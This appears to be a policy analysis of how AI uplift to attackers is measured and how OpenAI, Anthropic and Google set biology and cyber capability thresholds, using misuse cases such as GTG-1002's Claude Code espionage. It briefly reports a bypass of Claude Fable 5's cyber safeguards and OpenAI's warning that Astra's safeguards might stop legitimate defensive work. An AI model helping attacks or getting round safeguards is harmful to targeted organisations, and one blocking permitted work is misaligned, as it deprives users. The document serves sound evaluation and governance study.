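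Making money from an attack is harder to simulate. Researchers could plant fake customer records, ask participants to pick out the valuable ones, and hire actors to negotiate a ransom. This would show how long each stage takes, but not whether a real company would pay. These stages may be the slowest, so if a study that stops at the theft finds a tenfold increase in thefts, criminal income may rise by less.

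### Too few skilled people

Researchers struggle to recruit even people without specialist skills. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, researchers invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable test teams across four weapons domains. Lin and colleagues had only ten professionals, too few for reliable statistical tests. Testing a company's own staff is easier, but staff may be more technically skilled than many of the attackers a study is meant to represent, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations.

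One remedy is to have each person work both with and without AI, on similar targets in random order. Skilled people differ a lot in speed, so it helps to compare each person with themselves. In the earlier example, if a person's times on two similar targets have a correlation of 0.5, about a dozen people could replace the two groups totalling 42. Researchers would have to choose the targets, since developers in METR's study held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. People also learn from the first target, but random order prevents this from consistently favouring one condition.

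### Agents alone are not people with agents

A test of AI agents working alone doesn't measure uplift, because no person takes part. The AI Security Institute did not measure how much the models that solved Zero Energy would help a human attacker, but it noted that a person guiding them might improve the results. A confused beginner might make the results worse.

If an agent succeeds when given only a simple goal, however, the test gives a reasonable idea of what a novice could do, though not of how many novices would succeed. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) proposes using large human studies to develop cheaper tests that researchers can repeat often. For hacking, researchers could run the seven groups once, find out which agent-only tests best predict what people achieve, and rely on those tests until the next human trial.

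### Models that change during the study

RAND published its trial of chatbots in May 2026, four months after the trial ended. By then, agents using newer models could solve every challenge in it. Researchers can keep the AI from changing during a trial by agreeing with the provider to keep one version available, and the 2026 guidelines for randomised trials recommend fixing the version. But the results will still describe an older model by the time they are published.

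Researchers could update the results faster by reusing data from the control groups, which work without AI, and repeating only the groups with AI, because people's unaided ability probably changes much more slowly than the models do. Each update would still need a small new control group to check that the new participants resemble the old ones. Researchers would also have to make sure this group doesn't secretly use AI, which will get harder as AI becomes part of ordinary software.

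Researchers also need to reset the test machines between models. In RAND's tests with agents, one model used progress that another had made on the same system, which saved it time and money. A real attacker could benefit from an earlier break-in in the same way, but in a trial this would make the second model look better than it was.

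## Should thresholds track help to novices or the scaling of operations?

Uplift studies matter most when an AI company decides how to release a new model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework with capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company applies stronger safeguards. The wording of those thresholds determines what the companies have to test. A trial with novices can show whether a model helps them, but it could miss a model that lets professionals attack ten times as many targets.

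### What happens at a threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Before OpenAI releases a model that reaches High in biology or cybersecurity, it must have safeguards against misuse. A Critical model needs safeguards during development as well, and OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified them. The framework covers only severe harm, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which is far more than any operation in the threat reports caused.

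Thresholds now bind Anthropic less than they used to. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company's first policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The current version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now promises to delay development only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead with a model that could automate AI research.

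Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Google DeepMind (2025) says it also applies some safeguards before a model reaches one.

### What the thresholds say

A model reaches OpenAI's High level for biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice, and compares the model's help with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Anthropic's first biological threshold similarly covers models that could significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it.

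OpenAI's fixed date stops the baseline from rising with each new model. Otherwise, a series of small improvements could add up to a large danger without any one model crossing the threshold. But a trial can't easily give its control group the internet of 2021, so researchers compare the model with whatever is available at the time.

The next biological thresholds concern experts. OpenAI's Critical level applies if a model can help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process with laboratory tools and no human intervention. Anthropic's second threshold applies if a model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to new weapons capable of causing an event at least as bad as COVID-19. Its example is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few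 hundred leading specialists.

OpenAI's cyber thresholds don't mention novices. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", including by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from a single high-level goal.

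Anthropic's scaling policy has no cyber threshold. The company deals with most hacking through its usage policy and bans, and reserves the scaling policy for the catastrophic risks it considers most important.

The September 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* used broader terms. A model reached the biological level if it would help actors with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale, and the cyber level if it would help anyone that much with high-impact attacks. In April 2026 Google added a second kind of threshold, Tracked Capability Levels, in some areas. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the addition but objects that the company still relies on its own judgment, with little outside accountability.

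The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI uses both tests. It defines biological and cyber risks as significantly lowering barriers to entry for malicious actors or significantly increasing the impact they can achieve, and gives attack scaling as an example for cyber. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has separate risk tiers for the same areas.

| Threshold | What the model has to do | Form |
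|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology, High | Help a novice create a known threat | Help to novices |
| Anthropic, known weapons | Help people with basic training obtain and use one | Help to novices |
| Google, biology, 2025 | Help actors with low to medium resources | Help to weaker actors |
| OpenAI, biology, Critical | Help an expert create a new threat, or do everything itself | Help to experts, or automation |
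| Anthropic, novel weapons | Replace a rare specialist | Help to experts |
| Google, cyber, 2025 | Help anyone with high-impact attacks | Any of the four |
| OpenAI, cyber, High | Remove a bottleneck to scaling | Removal of limits on scale, or automation |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Exploit hardened systems or run new kinds of attack unaided | Automation |
| EU code, both areas | Lower barriers to entry or increase impact | Help to novices, or removal of limits on scale |

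OpenAI's framework also treats scale very differently from its threat reports. OpenAI tracks an area of risk only if the harm is "net new", meaning that it could not be caused with existing tools "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". A large enough gain in scale therefore counts as new. In its threat reports, OpenAI mostly asked whether public tools already offered the same capability. So the help a model gives an attacker could be "limited, incremental" by the standard of the threat reports and still remove a bottleneck by the standard of the framework.

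### Why biology and hacking got different thresholds

For pathogens, the number of people capable of an attack matters more than how fast they can work. Suppose that 1,000 people could make a dangerous pathogen, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year. We would then expect 0.001 attacks a year. If AI raised the number of capable people to 100,000, we would expect 0.1 attacks a year, or about one a decade. Making the original 1,000 people ten times faster would matter much less, because very few of them want to carry out even one attack.

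Now suppose that 1,000 criminal groups each extort 20 organisations a year and cause $100,000 of damage each time, or $2 billion in total. A thousand novices who each extorted two organisations would add $200 million. AI that let the existing groups extort ten times as many organisations would add $18 billion.

OpenAI gives much the same reasons. It worries that models rated High in biology would make terrorist attacks by non-state actors more likely and more frequent, and that those rated High in cyber would increase "the volume of existing cyberattacks".

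Companies did not always draw the line this way. Google's first framework, from May 2024, had a cyber level for models that could enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks. In February 2025 Google replaced it with a level for models that cut the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. This was the clearest scaling criterion any of the three companies had published, but in September Google replaced it with the broader wording about expected harm.

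OpenAI, by contrast, dropped a level that tracked productivity. Its 2023 framework had four levels, and a model could reach Medium in cyber by making skilled operators more productive at key tasks. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* notes that the 2025 version kept only High and Critical. Dropping Medium removed no protection, because OpenAI could already release models at that level. But it ended the only requirement that OpenAI report when a model was making attackers faster before it made them dangerous in a new way.

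### Two criteria and four operations

The misuse cases show how much the choice of criterion matters. A model meets a simplified novice criterion if it lets someone with only basic technical training break into an organisation that they couldn't have broken into with 2021 tools. It meets a simplified scaling criterion if it removes a labour shortage that limited how many organisations a group could attack or how long it could keep attacking them.

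| Operation | Novice criterion | Scaling criterion |
|---|---|---|
| STORM-0817, Iranian spyware developers, 2024 | No evidence | No evidence |
| GTG-1002, espionage run through Claude Code, 2025 | Not met | Met |
| GTG-50029, the French-speaking hacktivist, 2026 | Unclear | Met |
| GTG-20006, Russian-speaking spies, 2026 | Not met | Perhaps |

STORM-0817 used ChatGPT to fix and extend its own code. OpenAI reported no break-in that depended on ChatGPT, and nothing suggests that using it let the group pursue more targets.

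GTG-1002 was well resourced and professional, so it can't meet a criterion about novices. It does meet the scaling criterion, because operators spent minutes on break-ins that took Claude hours, and the group pursued about 30 organisations. It might not meet a stricter criterion that requires automation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objects that the High level for cyber requires "automating", although AI might greatly strengthen human attackers well before it automates their work. GTG-1002 is close to that situation, since people still approved the important steps. OpenAI's wording allows a broader reading, because it lists automation as one way of removing a bottleneck, but a company that wanted to avoid the High rating could argue that the model GTG-1002 used had not automated an operation from end to end.

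Whether the hacktivist meets the novice criterion depends on what they could do before using AI, which Anthropic didn't publish. The scaling criterion depends less on this, because the hacktivist attacked 42 organisations alone, which would have been a great deal of work for almost any individual without AI.

GTG-20006 had skilled members long before it used Claude. It may meet the scaling criterion because its agents rebuilt malware that security software had caught, but this is uncertain because nobody knows how long the rebuilding took.

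Companies apply thresholds to models rather than to operations, so a "met" in the table is much more informative than a "not met". If one group used a model to remove a limit, the model can do that, but a group that didn't remove the limit may simply not have tried, as with STORM-0817 and GPT-4o.

### What each criterion would miss

If AI mostly makes existing attackers more productive, a threshold based on help to novices will not be triggered as the damage grows. In the example above, annual losses rise from $2 billion to $20 billion with no new attackers. OpenAI's definition of severe harm might not cover this either, since $20 billion is well short of the hundreds of billions it specifies. OpenAI also requires that severe harm be felt immediately or be impossible to remedy, which does not describe losses that build up over thousands of separate thefts very well.

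If AI mostly gives people new abilities, a novice criterion will work, but only if companies test models against it before release. Threat reports arrive too late to help, because investigators can find a newly capable novice only after that person has used the model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that this delay is tolerable because a company can withdraw a model it serves through its own systems, and small-scale misuse will probably come to light before large-scale misuse. This argument is reasonable for most hacking but less reassuring in biology, where the first visible misuse could be a serious attack. It doesn't apply to open models, which a developer can't recall.

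The best argument for novice criteria is that researchers can test them in a randomised trial, and in biology a positive result has a clear link to catastrophe. But such trials are slow and expensive, and even the largest laboratory trial was inconclusive. Novice criteria also don't cover most of the people in the published cases, such as working scientists and experienced hackers.

Biological criteria based on help to novices have also become less useful for comparing new models, because the leading models now meet them or come too close to rule it out. Anthropic has applied the protections for its first biological threshold since Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when it could no longer show that a model was safely below that threshold. OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in biology, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). These criteria still justify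 safeguards, but they can't show whether the next model is more dangerous.

Scaling criteria suit hacking better because they cover both skilled attackers and beginners. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends a similar approach in which companies identify the bottlenecks in an attack where AI could help most. But there is no agreement on how much scaling is too much. OpenAI doesn't say how many more operations an attacker must be able to run before a bottleneck counts as removed, so outsiders can't check its judgment and the company has a lot of freedom in making it.

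### How companies classified recent models

In practice, companies have relied mainly on tests of the model itself. OpenAI rated ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, as High in biology. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI's models solved 27% of a set of hacking puzzles in August 2025 and 76% in November, and that the company was preparing as though each new model could reach High in cyber. OpenAI first treated a released model as High in cyber in February 2026, about five months after Anthropic detected that GTG-1002 had used Anthropic's model to do much of what the threshold describes.

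In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached Critical. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that it had. The evidence came from three kinds of test:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training.
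- OpenAI therefore built a private version from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, all disclosed more recently. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days that weren't part of the test.
- In assessments led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that took over the computer when the browser opened a file. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

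This is strong evidence that Astra can produce zero-day exploits for well-defended software. It is weaker evidence that Astra can do so for "many" systems, as OpenAI's threshold requires, because OpenAI described only one browser and one operating system in detail. OpenAI also paraphrased its criterion loosely. The framework requires a model to work "without human intervention", while the announcement describes Astra as working without "a person guiding each step", which would also be true of a model that needed occasional help.

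None of the evidence came from a trial with people or from observed misuse, and none of it concerned scale. OpenAI did not report how many organisations an attacker with Astra could handle. The Critical level doesn't depend on that number, since it concerns what the model can do unaided against hard targets. That is closer to a test of whether AI has created an ability new to the world, and no attacker in the published misuse cases has clearly gained one.

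OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It had paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and kept larger training runs on hold until 28 August. The main safeguards were refusal training, filters and account monitoring. In tests of attempts to bypass them, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has to rely on the other safeguards to catch the requests Astra doesn't refuse. It initially gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber functions.

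OpenAI used the same levels in November, when it rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical in cyber and High in biology (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Mowshowitz doubts that the models deserve a Critical rating in biology but is not confident that they don't. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes in biological ability compared with earlier models, not a clear jump.

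The biology tests in that release no longer focus on novices. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one that asked the model to predict the results of 21 unpublished experiments, and another that measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow it could carry out alone, using harmless organisms. These tests are relevant to the Critical criteria about experts and automation. OpenAI may soon have to reword those criteria, though. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it is rewriting the framework because its models are reaching levels that it mostly defined in 2023.

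Anthropic restricted its strongest models because of the risk of hacking, even though it had no cyber threshold. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos but said it could not release the model publicly because hackers could use it to break into networks. This alarmed executives and officials, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026). In June it released Claude Fable 5, a version that Claims Journal's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described as blocked from cybersecurity tasks. Someone then found a way around the safeguards, which prompted US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that both models returned in July, with a new filter in Fable 5 that stopped the technique in more than 99% of cases.

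A company can act on a cyber risk without a written threshold. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public for months, which was arguably more cautious than what OpenAI did. But without a threshold, outsiders can't predict when Anthropic will impose such restrictions or judge whether it lifted them too early. The restrictions also make the threat reports harder to interpret. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos, which could mean that the safeguards work, that few attackers had access, or that investigators missed it.

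### Would a scaling threshold catch every coding agent?

The most serious practical objection to scaling criteria is that they would apply to almost any useful agent. An agent that helps one administrator manage 50 servers will also help one intruder attack that many. GTG-1002 used an ordinary coding product. A threshold set at doubling the number of targets an attacker could handle would probably have covered the coding agents of 2025, and millions of programmers would have faced extra checks because of a few criminals.

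OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long-running tasks with no obvious connection to hacking. Defenders need AI agents at least as much as attackers do, so safeguards that delay defenders could make some organisations less safe.

To avoid covering most ordinary coding agents, a threshold could count only attacks on reasonably hardened targets, as one part of OpenAI's High level does. Suppose an agent makes an intruder 14 times as productive against poorly protected organisations but only 1.2 times as productive against well-protected ones. The agent would meet a criterion that counted all targets but not one that counted only hardened targets. The narrower criterion would miss much of the harm, though, because small firms with weak defences are the ones that cheaper attacks put newly at risk.

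A company could avoid part of this dilemma by attaching different consequences to different measurements. If a model makes attackers much more productive against hardened targets, the company could restrict advanced cyber functions to verified users and leave the rest of the model alone. For poorly protected targets, it could just publish the number of successful attacks per operator-hour with each new model. A dental practice can't do much with the knowledge that a model has reached Critical, but its insurer and software supplier could use a warning that attackers can now complete five times as many attacks per hour on firms like it.
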